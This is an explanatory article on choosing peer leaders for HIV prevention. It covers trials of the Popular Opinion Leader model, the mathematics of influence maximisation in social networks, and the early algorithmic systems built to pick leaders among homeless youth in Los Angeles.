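# AI-chosen peer leaders and the steering of behaviour through social networks

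## Peer leaders, social networks and how behaviour spreads

Peer-led health programmes train a few members of a group, known as peer leaders, to promote behaviour such as regular HIV testing to the rest. HIV prevention researchers also call them peer change agents or popular opinion leaders. Training takes time and money, so organisers can train only a fraction of the group. For most of the method's history, they picked the people who seemed most popular.

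Computer scientists study the same decision as influence maximisation, the problem of choosing a limited number of people in a social network to train so that a message spreads furthest. Between 2016 and 2018, a team of computer scientists and social workers used an algorithm of this kind, as part of a system called CHANGE, to pick peer leaders for HIV prevention among young people experiencing homelessness in Los Angeles. *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention in youth experiencing homelessness* (Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, which enrolled 713 young people and tested whether behaviour changes more when software chooses the peer leaders. Sexual risk behaviour fell most clearly where the software had chosen them. The trial also bears on what to expect of AI systems that shape people's behaviour through their contacts.

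### Ties, seeds and contagion

A social network is a set of people and the ties among them. What counts as a tie depends on what researchers ask. In the Los Angeles trial, interviewers asked each participant "Who are your friends at this agency?" and recorded up to ten names (Rice, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2020, *Preliminary Results from a Peer-Led, Social Network Intervention, Augmented by Artificial Intelligence*). A person's contacts are the people they have ties to, and their degree is the number of those ties. According to *The Influence "Paradox"* (Hsiao and Christakis, 2026), degree is by far the most common way of identifying opinion leaders from their position in a network.

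A seed is a person chosen to start a spreading process. In one South African trial, the seeds were young women who received packs of HIV self-test kits and passed them on to other women they knew. In a peer-led programme, the peer leaders are the seeds.

Because degrees are uneven, a random person's friend has, on average, more friends than that person. This is called the friendship paradox. If one person in a group of four is friends with the other three, and those three do not know one another, the degrees are 3, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 1.5. If we pick one of the four at random and then pick one of that person's friends, we reach the well-connected person three times out of four and someone with degree 1 otherwise, so the friend's average degree is 2.5. An organiser can therefore ask randomly chosen people to name a friend, and so find well-connected people without mapping the whole network.

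People also tend to have ties to others like themselves, which is called homophily. If two friends both smoke, one may have taken it up from the other, or they may have met because they both smoked. A survey that finds smokers clustered together doesn't show which happened, and the second explanation gives no reason to think that persuading one friend to quit would influence the other. Hsiao and Christakis cite a study of media preferences in which opinion leaders were no more influential than anyone else once the researcher accounted for how people choose their friends.

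Behaviours also differ in how much encouragement they need. In a simple contagion, one contact is enough. News that a mobile testing van stops outside a drop-in centre every week can spread this way. In a complex contagion, people want to hear from several contacts, or see several of them act, before they act themselves. Insisting on condoms could well be a complex contagion, because a single enthusiastic friend is easy to ignore. Hsiao and Christakis express the encouragement needed as a threshold, the smallest share of a person's contacts who must have adopted a behaviour before that person does. At a threshold of one half, someone with six contacts waits until three of them have adopted it.

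The difference matters when choosing seeds. A leader with many ties can bring news to many people at once. But if most ties in a group run to one or two such leaders, the other members have few ties among themselves and will hardly hear the message from anyone else. Hsiao and Christakis argue that seeding the best-connected people therefore works less well the more a network's ties concentrate on them, especially for behaviours with high thresholds. They also distinguish a person's position from their willingness to change, since someone with many friends can reach many people and still be slow to take up anything new.

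### From training to changed norms

The best-known peer-led programme in HIV prevention is the Popular Opinion Leader model, which the HIV researcher Jeffrey Kelly and his colleagues first tried in gay bars in the American South around 1990. It is based on the theory of diffusion of innovations, which sorts a population by how early people take up something new, from innovators and early adopters to laggards. According to the theory, if enough trusted people adopt a behaviour early and endorse it openly, others revise their idea of what is normal in their circle, and the behaviour spreads even to people no leader spoke to.

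The *Compendium of HIV Prevention Interventions with Evidence of Effectiveness*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes the first version session by session. Bartenders nominated men who were popular with the other customers, and these men attended four 90-minute sessions. The first covered how HIV spreads, which behaviours protect against it and common misconceptions. In the second, facilitators explained that a persuasive health message should make the threat feel real, stress that changing one's behaviour can prevent AIDS, and come as a personal endorsement, with the speaker as the example. The third consisted of model conversations and role play. By the fourth, the men had held real conversations in the bars, and they reported how these had gone and planned more.

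Each leader agreed to hold at least 14 conversations. He wore a button with an ambiguous logo that matched posters on the walls, so that other customers would ask about it. In a typical conversation he would correct a misperception, describe what he did himself, such as keeping condoms nearby or avoiding sex when drunk, and recommend that his friend do the same. He also agreed to recruit another leader. Kelly later listed nine core elements of the model, which Kerr, Register-Mihalik and colleagues (2018) reproduce in *Using opinion leaders to address intervention gaps in concussion prevention*, a proposal to adapt the method to youth sport. One element is that organisers should train 15% of the target population over the life of the programme.

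For a programme to change behaviour, the people chosen have to attend the training, raise the subject with their friends and persuade them. The friends then have to act on it, and others have to see or hear them do so. The programme can fail at any of these steps, and a survey of the whole group a year later will seldom show which.

### The American trials

Kelly's team ran the first evaluation between 1989 and 1991 in three small cities, with 659 men in the baseline survey. They randomly chose Biloxi, Mississippi, to receive the programme first and used Hattiesburg, Mississippi, and Monroe, Louisiana, as comparisons. Men in Biloxi reported less anal sex without condoms and fewer partners. The Community Guide's *Interventions to Reduce Sexual Risk Behaviors or Increase Protective Behaviors*, a US summary of evidence, reports the results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome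 in one group by the odds in the other, so a value below 1 means lower odds. The ratio for any anal sex without a condom was 0.72, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 to 1.03, which just includes 1, meaning no difference. For condom use it was 1.64 (1.20 to 2.33). Comparing one city with two is weak evidence, since anything else that happened in Biloxi that year could have produced the same change. But the team then ran the programme in the other two cities and saw the same pattern.

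In a later and larger trial, reported in *Randomised, controlled, community-level HIV-prevention intervention for sexual-risk behaviour among homosexual men*, Kelly, Murphy and colleagues (1997) compared eight small cities, two each in Wisconsin, New York, West Virginia and Washington State. In four of them they recruited and trained popular men, and in the other four they only placed educational materials in the bars. They surveyed men entering the bars on three nights at the start and again a year later. In the cities with peer leaders, the average number of occasions of anal sex without a condom over the previous two months fell from 1.68 to 0.59, and the average share of occasions on which men used condoms rose from 44.7% to 66.8%. Risk behaviour fell significantly more there than in the comparison cities. Customers also took more condoms from the dispensers in those bars, which is a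 useful check on the men's self-reports. The number of partners barely differed between the two groups of cities, with an odds ratio of 0.97.

These large effects made the model's reputation, but they come from a selected part of the data. According to CDC's *Popular Opinion Leader (POL)* (2022), the trial was meant to include 16 communities but excluded eight. The analysis then dropped men who were passing through and men with one exclusive partner, who together made up 32% of those surveyed at the start and 39% at follow-up. There is some reason to drop them, since they had either little exposure to the programme or less reason to change. But settling down with one partner can itself be a response to a safer-sex campaign, so leaving out the men who did so may distort the comparison. Because of these exclusions, the 1997 trial does not meet CDC's criteria for good evidence, although the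 small 1991 study does.

### Five countries, no advantage

British researchers tried the idea among gym users in London and in gay bars in Glasgow, with little or no change in behaviour. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) then funded a much bigger trial in China, India, Peru, Russia and Zimbabwe, which ran from 2002 to 2007 and was reported in *Results of the NIMH Collaborative HIV/Sexually Transmitted Disease Prevention Trial* (NIMH Collaborative HIV/STD Prevention Trial Group, 2010). In each country, researchers chose 20 to 40 venues, paired those with similar levels of sexual risk, and randomly picked one venue in each pair to get peer leaders. *Popular opinion leaders add no benefit to intensive HIV prevention*, from the HIV news service aidsmap, reports 18,147 participants and lists the venues as markets in China, wine shops in India, poor urban neighbourhoods in Peru,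 trade school dormitories in Russia and villages in Zimbabwe.

After two years, the share of people reporting unprotected sex had fallen by about 33% both in venues with peer leaders and in those without. The fall ranged from 11% to 64% across countries, but peer leaders did not add to it in any of them. New sexually transmitted infections fell by roughly a fifth in both groups. Genital herpes was less common in the peer-leader venues in China and Russia, but with five countries and several infections to compare, one or two such differences could arise by chance.

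The trial group explains its result by the care and interviews that all participants received, with or without peer leaders, which it believes were enough to change behaviour by themselves. Participants had access to condoms, tests and treatment for infections, and counselling. They were also interviewed for 45 minutes about their sexual behaviour, alcohol and drug use at the start, after one year and after two. This was far more than the usual care in these countries. If the explanation is right, the trial measured what peer leaders add to an intensive clinical service and found no detectable effect. It did not test peer leaders where no such service exists, which is where a health department would most want to use them.

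If the researchers had followed only the venues with peer leaders, they would have seen risk behaviour fall by a third and would probably have credited the leaders. But repeated questions about sex, together with tests and advice, had the same effect without the leaders. A fall over time within one group is therefore weak evidence that a programme of this kind works, and its effect has to be measured as a difference between groups.

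### Wrong messages or wrong leaders

Kelly (2004) argued that the programmes in London and Glasgow failed because they left out much of what makes the model work, and so had not really tested it. He pointed to the model's nine core elements, six of which concern the leaders' conversations: how leaders learn to start them, what an effective message contains, weekly practice and role play, goals for the coming week, a review of how the talks went, and the logos that prompt them. On this account, a leader who passes on facts about HIV but does not personally recommend safer sex is delivering the wrong message, however popular he is. In their reply, *Popular opinion leaders in London*, Elford, Bolding and Sherr (2004) accepted that the American trials gave clear evidence for peer education and reported that the London programme had made no significant difference to gay men's risk behaviour at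 a community level.

This kind of explanation is hard to refute, because almost any failed programme will have departed from the original in some way. It also fits the five-country trial less well, because the leaders there received training, adapted to each country and culture, in how to promote safer sex in everyday conversation.

Schneider, Zhou and Laumann (2015) observed in *A new HIV prevention network approach* that programmes chose peer leaders in many different ways, mostly by personal attributes. They proposed choosing leaders by how central they are in the network and whether they connect parts of it that otherwise have little contact. Schneider's grant summary, on a University of Chicago profile page, gives the reasoning. Health officials' messages are often of limited interest even to people at high risk of HIV. When the message is dull, listeners focus more on who is speaking,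 so the choice of speaker can matter more than the wording.

The two explanations call for different remedies, better training in one case and better selection in the other, and the evidence from the British programmes and the five-country trial doesn't show which is right. To find out, a study would have to hold the training constant and vary only how leaders are chosen, which is what the Los Angeles team set out to do. A third possibility is that neither remedy helps much where customers are near-strangers. *Social and Structural HIV Prevention in Alcohol-Serving Establishments*, a review of programmes in bars and similar venues, found that the model seemed to work in American gay bars but not in British gay bars, Indian wine shops or Zimbabwean beer halls. According to the review, the American bars all had a close-knit clientele who knew and often trusted one another.

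The meaning of "popular" has also changed. Kelly's team relied on bartenders, who could judge whether a man was liked and trusted as well as how many people he knew. Later researchers measured popularity by degree, the number of ties a person has, because it is easy to define and compare. Poor results from leaders chosen by degree therefore do not show that leaders chosen by bartenders would have done as badly.

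### What the pooled trials show

*The key design features and effectiveness of social network interventions for HIV* (Mukoka, Msosa and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent systematic review of such programmes for HIV testing. It covers only low- and middle-income countries and includes 13 studies, eight of them randomised trials, from a search of the literature up to June 2023. In most of the studies, researchers recruited and trained seeds, who brought test kits, invitation coupons or encouragement to people they knew. The table gives the combined results for programmes compared with approaches that did not use networks. A risk ratio of 1.12 means that 56 of every 100 people took a test, where 50 would have otherwise.

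| Outcome | Pooled risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People approached who took an HIV test | 1.12 | 1.08 to 1.17 |
| People tested who learned for the first time that they had HIV | 0.88 | 0.74 to 1.04 |
| Entry into treatment or preventive care | 0.97 | 0.86 to 1.08 |

So these programmes get somewhat more people tested, but there is no good evidence that they find a higher share of undiagnosed infections or bring more people into care. The testing result comes from only two trials, one in Zambia with 965 female sex workers and one in Uganda with 960, in which peer leaders handed out self-test kits or coupons for them. As Mukoka and colleagues point out, peer educators also supported the women in the comparison groups. Much of the 12% may therefore reflect the convenience of the tests rather than the influence of one woman on another.

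The averages also omit the two most striking results, which Mukoka and colleagues left out of the pooled estimates because they differed so much from the rest. In Peru, peer leaders who encouraged men to get tested through Facebook groups raised uptake 2.6-fold. In India, a programme that recruited people who inject drugs through their acquaintances found new infections at 2.8 times the rate of an ordinary testing centre. Mukoka and colleagues suggest that the Indian programme did so well because people who share needles can infect one another directly, so following their ties leads to others at high risk, whereas sex workers who know each other pose no such direct risk to one another. If that is right, the value of a network depends on whether the people who pass the message to one another could also pass on the virus.

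The review gives little guidance on whom to choose. In some studies staff picked the seeds; in others they approached people at random or advertised on social media. Only one of the 13 studies collected any network data before selecting seeds, and that was a count of how many people each candidate knew.

### Young people experiencing homelessness

About 4.2 million young people in the United States go through some form of homelessness each year. Studies have found that 2% to 11% of homeless young people have HIV, up to ten times the rate among those with stable housing. Wilder and colleagues attribute the risk to the lack of stable housing itself and to the large share of them who belong to already disadvantaged racial, ethnic and gender minorities.

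Peers are central to both the risks these young people take and the precautions they adopt, so researchers were calling for a peer leader programme designed for them well before the Los Angeles trial. Drop-in centres offered a place to run one. They provide food, clothing and help from case managers, and they attract a wider range of young people than emergency shelters do, including those who sleep outdoors or move between friends' sofas. But the clientele changes quickly, so a message that starts with a few peer leaders has to spread through the network before its members move on. Rice and colleagues waited six months between rounds of recruitment at the same centre so that enough new arrivals would have replaced the earlier group.

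## The mathematics of choosing whom to influence

Around 2001 the computer scientists Pedro Domingos and Matthew Richardson asked which few customers a company should give free samples to so that recommendations carry the product furthest. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) turned this question into the optimisation problem that researchers have used since. The problem starts with a network of n people and a rule for how a message passes between them. The people given the message at the start are called seeds. For any set S of seeds, f(S) is the expected number of people the message has reached by the time it stops spreading, including the seeds. The task is to find a set S of at most k people that makes f(S) as large as possible.

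The rule they studied most is the independent cascade. At the start, only the seeds have the message. Each seed gets one chance to pass it to each contact, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Everyone who has just received the message then gets one chance with each of their own contacts who don't yet have it. The process ends when a round reaches no one new. In the general version, each tie can have its own probability, which can be higher in one direction than in the other. The cascade depends on chance, so f(S) is an average over all the ways it could go.

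### Nine people, two seeds

For example, in a network of nine people, Ana and Ben both have ties to the same four people, and Gia has ties to the remaining two. There are no other ties, p is 0.5, and there is money to train two people.

Ana and Ben have four ties each and nobody else has more than two, so an organiser who chooses the most popular people picks them. Each of their four shared contacts misses the message only if both Ana and Ben fail to pass it on, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so each hears it with probability 0.75. The message can't reach Gia or her two contacts, so the expected number of people reached, including Ana and Ben, is 2 + 4 × 0.75 = 5.

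Greedy selection works differently. It adds one seed at a time, and each time takes whoever raises f the most, given the seeds already chosen. To see what Ana is worth on her own, add up everyone she might reach:

- Ana herself counts as 1.
- Ben can get the message through any of the four shared contacts. Each route needs two ties to work, so it succeeds with probability 0.25. All four routes fail with probability 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.316, which leaves Ben a chance of 0.684.
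- Each shared contact hears from Ana directly with probability 0.5. If that fails, the message can still arrive through Ben, provided he got it from one of the other three (1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.578) and passes it on (0.5). The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.578 × 0.5 ≈ 0.645 each, or 2.578 for the four.

Ana's expected reach is therefore 1 + 0.684 + 2.578 ≈ 4.26 people. Ben's is the same by symmetry, a shared contact's is 3.77 and Gia's is 2, so greedy selection starts with Ana or Ben. If it starts with Ana, adding Ben raises the total by only 0.74, to 5, because Ana already reaches most of the people he knows and probably reaches him too. Adding Gia raises it by 2, because she brings in herself and, on average, one of her two contacts. Greedy selection therefore picks Ana and Gia and reaches about 6.26 people, a quarter more than choosing the two most popular people.

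No other pair does better in this case. Two seeds in Ana's group can reach at most its six members, and if each group gets one seed, Ana and Gia are the best choices in their groups.

### Why the best set is hard to find

With nine people there are only 36 pairs to compare. An organiser who wants 15 leaders from a group of 100, the share that Kelly's model recommends, has about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ possible sets to choose from. A clever method can often find the best option without checking most of the others, but Kempe and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method that always found the best seeds would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one.

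Their proof uses the special case in which leaders always get the message through to the people they know, and those people pass nothing on. Here f(S) is the number of leaders plus the number of other people known to at least one of them. Deciding whether k leaders can reach everyone is then the same as deciding whether k sets from a given collection together contain every element. This is the set cover problem, a classic hard problem in computer science. Any method that solved influence maximisation exactly would therefore also solve set cover.

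The same special case shows how greedy selection can miss the best pair of leaders. Suppose there are six people, numbered 1 to 6. Dee knows 2, 3, 4 and 5, Eva knows 1, 2 and 3, and Finn knows 4, 5 and 6. Greedy selection picks Dee first, because she knows the most people, and then adds Eva or Finn, which reaches seven people including the leaders. Eva and Finn together would have reached eight.

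### Diminishing returns and the 63% guarantee

How bad can such mistakes get? The answer depends on a property of f called submodularity, or diminishing returns: a further seed adds no more to a larger set of seeds than to a smaller set within it. In symbols, if S is contained in T, then for any person v

f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {v}) − f(T).

Ben illustrates it. He adds 4.26 people when there are no other seeds and 0.74 once Ana is one.

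To prove that f always has this property under the independent cascade, Kempe and colleagues imagine flipping the coins for all the ties before the cascade starts. A tie whose coin comes up "success" is live, and the others are blocked. The timing of the flips doesn't affect the outcome. The message reaches a person exactly when a path of live ties leads to them from some seed. For one fixed result of the coin flips, each potential seed v has a definite set of people it can reach, and the reach of S is the number of people in at least one of its seeds' sets. Adding v contributes only the people whom the existing seeds don't already reach, and that group can't grow as seeds are added. So diminishing returns hold for every result of the coin flips, and therefore also for f, which is a weighted average of the reach over those results.

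The guarantee follows from a short argument that George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher published in 1978. Call the best possible value OPT, and suppose greedy selection has so far chosen S. If we added all k members of the best set to S, the total would be at least OPT, so together they would close the whole shortfall OPT − f(S). By diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least as much as their joint gain. At least one of the k must therefore close at least 1/k of the shortfall, and greedy selection takes someone at least as good. Each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the shortfall, so after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of OPT is missing. For two seeds this bound is a quarter, so greedy selection reaches at least 75% of the best value. As k grows, the bound rises towards 1/e, about 37%, where e ≈ 2.718. The guarantee for any number of seeds is therefore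 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value.

In practice, software estimates f by simulating many cascades instead of computing it exactly. This lowers the guarantee to 1 − 1/e − ε, where ε can be made as small as desired with more computing. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2015), in the longer journal version of their paper, show that guaranteeing any fraction above 1 − 1/e is NP-hard. This limit applies to networks in which influence may run only one way along a tie. Seddighin (2026) notes in *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time* that Sanjeev Khanna and Brendan Lucier found in 2014 that a somewhat better guarantee is possible when every tie carries influence equally in both directions.

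The 63% is a worst case, and greedy selection often does much better. Kempe and colleagues tried it on a network of 10,748 physicists, with ties between those who had written a paper together. In a model where people respond to the combined weight of their contacts, greedy selection reached about 18% more people than picking the physicists with the most ties, and over 40% more than picking those with the shortest average distance to everyone else. Both simpler rules did worse because, as with Ana and Ben, many of the best-connected physicists were close to one another, so seeding all of them was wasteful.

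Their results also depended heavily on p. At 1%, each seed brought in only about three further people. At 10%, the first well-chosen seed reached almost a quarter of the network, and further popular seeds added almost nothing, because the first had probably reached them already. With more than 12 seeds, people picked at random did better than the most popular. These were simulations, and greedy selection chose its seeds using the same model that scored them. The results show that the method optimises f well, but not that physicists, or anyone else, pass things on in this way.

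### Searching backwards

Greedy selection needs an estimate of f for every candidate at every step. Kempe and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated cascades for each set they evaluated. At that rate, picking 30 seeds from their network of physicists would take more than three billion cascades if every candidate were re-estimated at each step. In 2007, Jure Leskovec and colleagues used diminishing returns to reduce the number of estimates. A candidate's gain can only fall as the set grows, so a candidate whose last estimated gain is already below the best found so far in that step doesn't need a new estimate. Even with this shortcut, greedy selection is too slow for a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

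In 2014 Christian Borgs, Michael Brautbar, Jennifer Chayes and Brendan Lucier found a much faster way to choose seeds. Their method picks one person at random and works backwards to find who could have reached them. For each contact who might have passed the message to that person, the software flips a coin that lands heads with probability p. Whenever it lands heads, the software repeats the step from that contact. The starting person and the people found this way form a reverse reachable set, which is everyone who, as a seed, would have got the message to the starting person in that run of coin flips.

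Reverse reachable sets are useful because the chance that a random one contains at least one member of S is exactly f(S)/n. We can check this for Gia alone. The starting person is Gia with probability 1/9, and then the set certainly contains her. The starting person is one of her two contacts with probability 2/9, and then the set contains her half the time. Her total chance of being in the set is therefore 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9, and multiplying by nine gives 2, the value of f for Gia alone.

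To choose seeds, the software draws a large number of these sets and picks the person who appears in the most of them. It then discards the sets that contain that person and picks again from the rest, until it has k seeds. It uses the same batch of sets to compare all candidates, so it doesn't need new simulations at each step.

The running time depends mainly on how many sets the method needs. The estimates must be accurate for every group of k seeds that greedy selection might return. There are roughly nᵏ such groups, so the number of samples has to grow in proportion to k. In a network with m ties, the total time grows roughly as (n + m) × k. Borgs and his colleagues first stated a time without the factor k and later corrected it.

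Two papers removed that factor in September 2026. Zhang (2026), in *Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time*, gives a randomised algorithm for the independent cascade and proves that it works for any network, any budget k from 1 to n, any ε up to 1/4 and any δ below 1/2. The algorithm returns at most k seeds, and with probability at least 1 − δ their expected reach is at least a fraction 1 − 1/e − ε of the best possible. Its expected running time is at most a constant times (m + n) × ε⁻³ × log(2n/δ). Seddighin proves that an algorithm can achieve the same fraction in time proportional to n + m, apart from powers of log n and a factor that depends on ε, and fail with probability at most n⁻⁷. The powers of log n are large, with one central step including a factor of log n to the fourteenth power.

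Seddighin shows that simply drawing fewer sets and stopping early fails. He constructs networks on which the method of Borgs and colleagues, limited to near-linear time, reaches only a fraction of the best value, and that fraction shrinks as the budget k grows, roughly as k^(−1/4). His own algorithm works in phases. When the current samples no longer represent the people still to be reached, it draws new ones only from the part of the problem that the chosen seeds leave uncovered, and it cuts off searches that grow too long.

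Zhang's algorithm fills about εk/3 of the seed positions at random, favouring people whose contacts would take long to search. A backward search can then stop as soon as it reaches one of these people, because the final set is certain to cover that sample. This eliminates most of the long searches, and giving up so few positions weakens the guarantee only slightly. However, halving ε for greater accuracy multiplies the bound on the running time by eight, compared with four for earlier methods.

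Zhang credits Seddighin with the first such algorithm. The two worked separately. Zhang developed his ideas and proofs in exchanges with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, while Seddighin reports using AI only to polish his text.

Dropping the factor k could matter a great deal to a platform that wants a thousand seeds among a million accounts, but it changes nothing for a drop-in centre, where ordinary greedy selection on a few hundred people is already quick. With ε at 0.1, the number of positions that Zhang's method gives away rounds down to zero for any budget below 30 seeds. Neither paper raises the 63% guarantee. Both also assume, like all the work described so far, that the network and p are known, which is not the case in a real programme.

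### A few more random seeds

Finding out who knows whom can cost more than any computation. In a 2018 draft of *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi cite an estimate of more than eight months and about $190,000, or nearly $1,600 a village, for network surveys in 120 Indian villages. To assess the value of this information, they compare two organisers. One has a complete map of the network and unlimited computing power, and picks the best s seeds. The other has no map and picks s + x people at random. They ask how large x must be for the second organiser to do as well as the first.

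Their first illustration is a star, in which one central person has ties to a very large number n of others who don't know each other. With p = 0.5, seeding the centre reaches about n/2 people. A random seed is almost certainly not the centre and passes the message to the centre half the time, so it reaches about n/4 people on average. With x random seeds, the centre misses the message only if all x fail to pass it on, which happens with probability (1/2)ˣ. Six random seeds therefore reach about 98% as many people as seeding the centre. The most influential people have many contacts, so a few random seeds will very probably include some of those contacts.

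The theorem in the draft extends this to three kinds of large random network: those where any two people are equally likely to have a tie, those where a few people have far more ties than the rest, and those with tightly knit clusters. It holds even if the first organiser knows in advance exactly who will pass the message to whom. If the network is not too sparse and p is not too low, the number of extra random seeds needed is vanishingly small compared with the size of the network. Otherwise, even that organiser reaches only a vanishing share of the population. In the published version, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) state that either a few more random seeds beat the best set, or the best set doesn't spread the message far either.

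The nine-person network behaves in the same way, small as it is. Averaged over every possible draw, three random seeds reach 6.29 people, slightly more than the 6.26 that Ana and Gia reach. Two random seeds reach 5.13, so picking names out of a hat beats picking the two most popular people. (These are averages, and an organiser draws only once. An unlucky draw of Gia and one of her contacts reaches 2.5.)

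This result depends on several assumptions. One is that extra seeds cost little compared with the survey. For an advertiser, another seed may cost only a free sample, but each extra peer leader needs hours of training. Another is that there is no time limit, since the theorem counts everyone the message ever reaches. When Akbarpour and colleagues stop the process after a fixed number of rounds, the bound on the extra seeds becomes a multiple of s that may grow with the network, though more slowly than the logarithm of its size. That could matter somewhere like a drop-in centre, where people move on within months. Even so, the gap stayed small in the Akbarpour team's simulations. On the networks of Chinese rice farmers, six random seeds did nearly as well as five central ones after only two rounds.

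The theorem also covers only typical networks of certain kinds as they grow without limit, and a particular group of young people may not resemble any of them. Eckles, Esfandiari and colleagues make this criticism in *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019) and look for guarantees that hold on every network.

### Buying part of the map

Eckles and colleagues consider an organiser who can gather information about the network only in small amounts. In one version, the organiser asks people to name some of their contacts, then asks those contacts, and so on. In another, the organiser gives a random person traceable coupons and sees who ends up using them. These trials show which people tend to appear in the same cascades, but don't reveal the ties between them. The algorithm then picks whoever appears in the most cascades, removes those cascades and repeats, much as with reverse reachable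 sets.

A number of trial runs roughly proportional to k² is provably enough to reach, in expectation, at least (1 − 1/e) × OPT − εn people. With ε = 0.05 and 200 people, the εn term lowers the guarantee by ten people, which could be most of what a few seeds achieve when p is low. Some loss of this kind is provably unavoidable. If the only connected people in a large network form one small clique, a modest number of random trial runs will almost certainly miss it. When organisers ask about ties instead, on some networks no method can guarantee any fixed share of OPT unless the number of questions grows as fast as n².

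These worst cases are far more pessimistic than the simulations. Eckles and colleagues tested the coupon method on a Facebook network from the University of Pennsylvania, with 41,536 people and about 1.36 million ties, at p = 0.01. About 200 trial runs were enough to do as well as greedy selection with the complete map. They then assumed that a seed costs 10, a trial run costs 1 and each person reached is worth 0.1. Four seeds and 44 trial runs gave the highest profit of the budgets they compared. For the same four seeds and ε = 0.1, the formula in their theorem requires about 21 million runs. A little information about a real network seems to be enough to choose good seeds, although the proof doesn't guarantee this.

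The simulations also partly support Akbarpour and colleagues, since knowing the network helped less with ten seeds than with two. A programme that trains 15% of its population may gain little from an expensive network map, at least if one contact is enough to pass the message on. Eckles and colleagues point out that friend targeting, the shortcut of seeding a friend of each randomly chosen person, had no theoretical guarantee under models like these.

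### When one contact is not enough

Everything so far assumes simple contagion. Suppose instead that people adopt a behaviour if and only if at least two of their contacts have. In the nine-person network, choosing Ana alone spreads the behaviour to nobody else. If Ben is chosen too, their four shared contacts also adopt, because each now has two contacts who have done so. Choosing Ben therefore adds one adopter (himself) if nobody else has been chosen, but five if Ana has, which is the reverse of diminishing returns.

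At the first step every candidate is worth exactly 1, so greedy selection has no basis for choosing between them and may well start with Gia. After Gia, every second choice adds only 1, for a total of 2, while the best pair reaches 6. Greedy selection then achieves a third of the best value, far below the 63% that held before. The table compares the two kinds of contagion on the same nine people.

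| Seeds | Expected reach if one contact can be enough (p = 0.5) | Expected reach if two contacts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben (most popular) | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| Ana and Gia | 6.26 | 2.00 |
| Two people at random | 5.13 | 2.81 |
| Three people at random | 6.29 | 4.79 |

The ranking reverses when people need to hear from both Ana and Ben, because the overlap between their contacts, a waste under simple contagion, now makes them effective. Scattered random seeds do badly because they seldom share a contact, and adding a third no longer makes up the difference. Akbarpour and colleagues say that their result fails under thresholds of this kind. This is also a practical concern. *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in 200 Malawian villages that found evidence that many farmers needed to learn about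 a new technique from several people before they tried it.

Kempe and colleagues prove that when thresholds are fixed and known, it is NP-hard to get within a factor of n¹⁻ᵋ of the best value in a network of n people, for any ε above zero. In the worst case, then, no fast method is guaranteed to reach many people beyond the seeds.

Thresholds don't always have this effect, however. In their linear threshold model, each of a person's contacts has a weight, the weights add up to at most 1, and the person adopts once the combined weight of adopting contacts passes a threshold. If each threshold is drawn at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, diminishing returns come back and so does the 63% guarantee. This is because some people then need very little encouragement, and a person's chance of adopting rises in proportion to the weight of their adopting contacts. Elchanan Mossel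 and Sebastien Roch later proved Kempe and colleagues' more general conjecture that the guarantee holds whenever each person's chance of adopting has diminishing returns, so that a second adopting friend adds no more to it than the first did.

That condition is an assumption about people, and it may well hold for news about a testing van but not for the practice of insisting on condoms. Where it doesn't hold, greedy selection under the independent cascade might spread the peer leaders too thinly.

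### Reach and behaviour

Even where the condition holds, the theorem is about f, which counts the people a message reaches in a model. The independent cascade treats hearing a message, acting on it and passing it on as a single event, but someone at a drop-in centre may tell friends about HIV testing without taking a test, or take one and tell nobody. In the basic model, people also never return to their earlier behaviour, whereas someone who starts using condoms may stop a few months later. Every seed is certain to start spreading the message, although trained peer leaders may drop out or find the subject too awkward to raise.

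The guarantee also compares greedy selection only with the best set of the same size, not with having no peer leaders at all. If p is close to zero, even the best set reaches hardly anyone beyond its own members, so a guarantee of 63% of its reach is worth little. The five-country trial, in which peer leaders made no detectable difference, is therefore consistent with the theorems here.

The benefit of choosing better leaders depends on how people respond to the message. Suppose one in ten of the people reached takes an HIV test as a result. In the nine-person network, choosing Ana and Gia over Ana and Ben then raises the expected number of extra tests from 0.5 to 0.63. If better training doubled the share who act to one in five, Ana and Ben would produce 1.0 expected extra tests, a gain about four times as large. With other numbers, selection could matter more than training. The mathematics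 can't show which case applies, because f doesn't include the share of people who act on what they hear.

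## Simulations and pilot studies behind the system used in the trial

Influence maximisation normally requires three things that a drop-in centre lacks: a complete map of the network, a known propagation probability p and seeds who are certain to take part. Nobody there keeps a list of friendships, and Yadav, Chan and colleagues (2016) note in *Using Social Networks to Aid Homeless Shelters* that compiling one through interviews usually took many months and cost thousands of dollars. Researchers can't estimate p from past data either. Wilder and colleagues point out in their report on the Los Angeles trial that methods for learning it typically need hundreds of cascades on the same network, but a single round of a peer-led programme takes months. Chosen leaders may also miss the training because they have been arrested or can't afford the bus fare.

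Staff can train only three or four young people at a time, so they hold a series of sessions. Between sessions they find out who came and learn more about the network. A good method should use that information to choose the next group.

### Three earlier systems

The Los Angeles team built three systems before CHANGE. The first, PSINET, was designed for networks in which some ties were uncertain. As Yadav (2018) explains in *Artificial Intelligence for Low-Resource Communities*, it gives each doubtful tie a probability of being real and generates a set of possible networks by keeping or dropping these ties at random. It simulates the effect of training different groups in each network and recommends the group that gets the most votes across the networks. The new leaders then tell staff who their friends are, which settles some of the doubtful ties before the next session. In simulations on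 two networks of about 155 homeless young people, PSINET reached about 60% more people, not counting the leaders, than choosing leaders by their number of ties did. But it could not handle more than two leaders per session.

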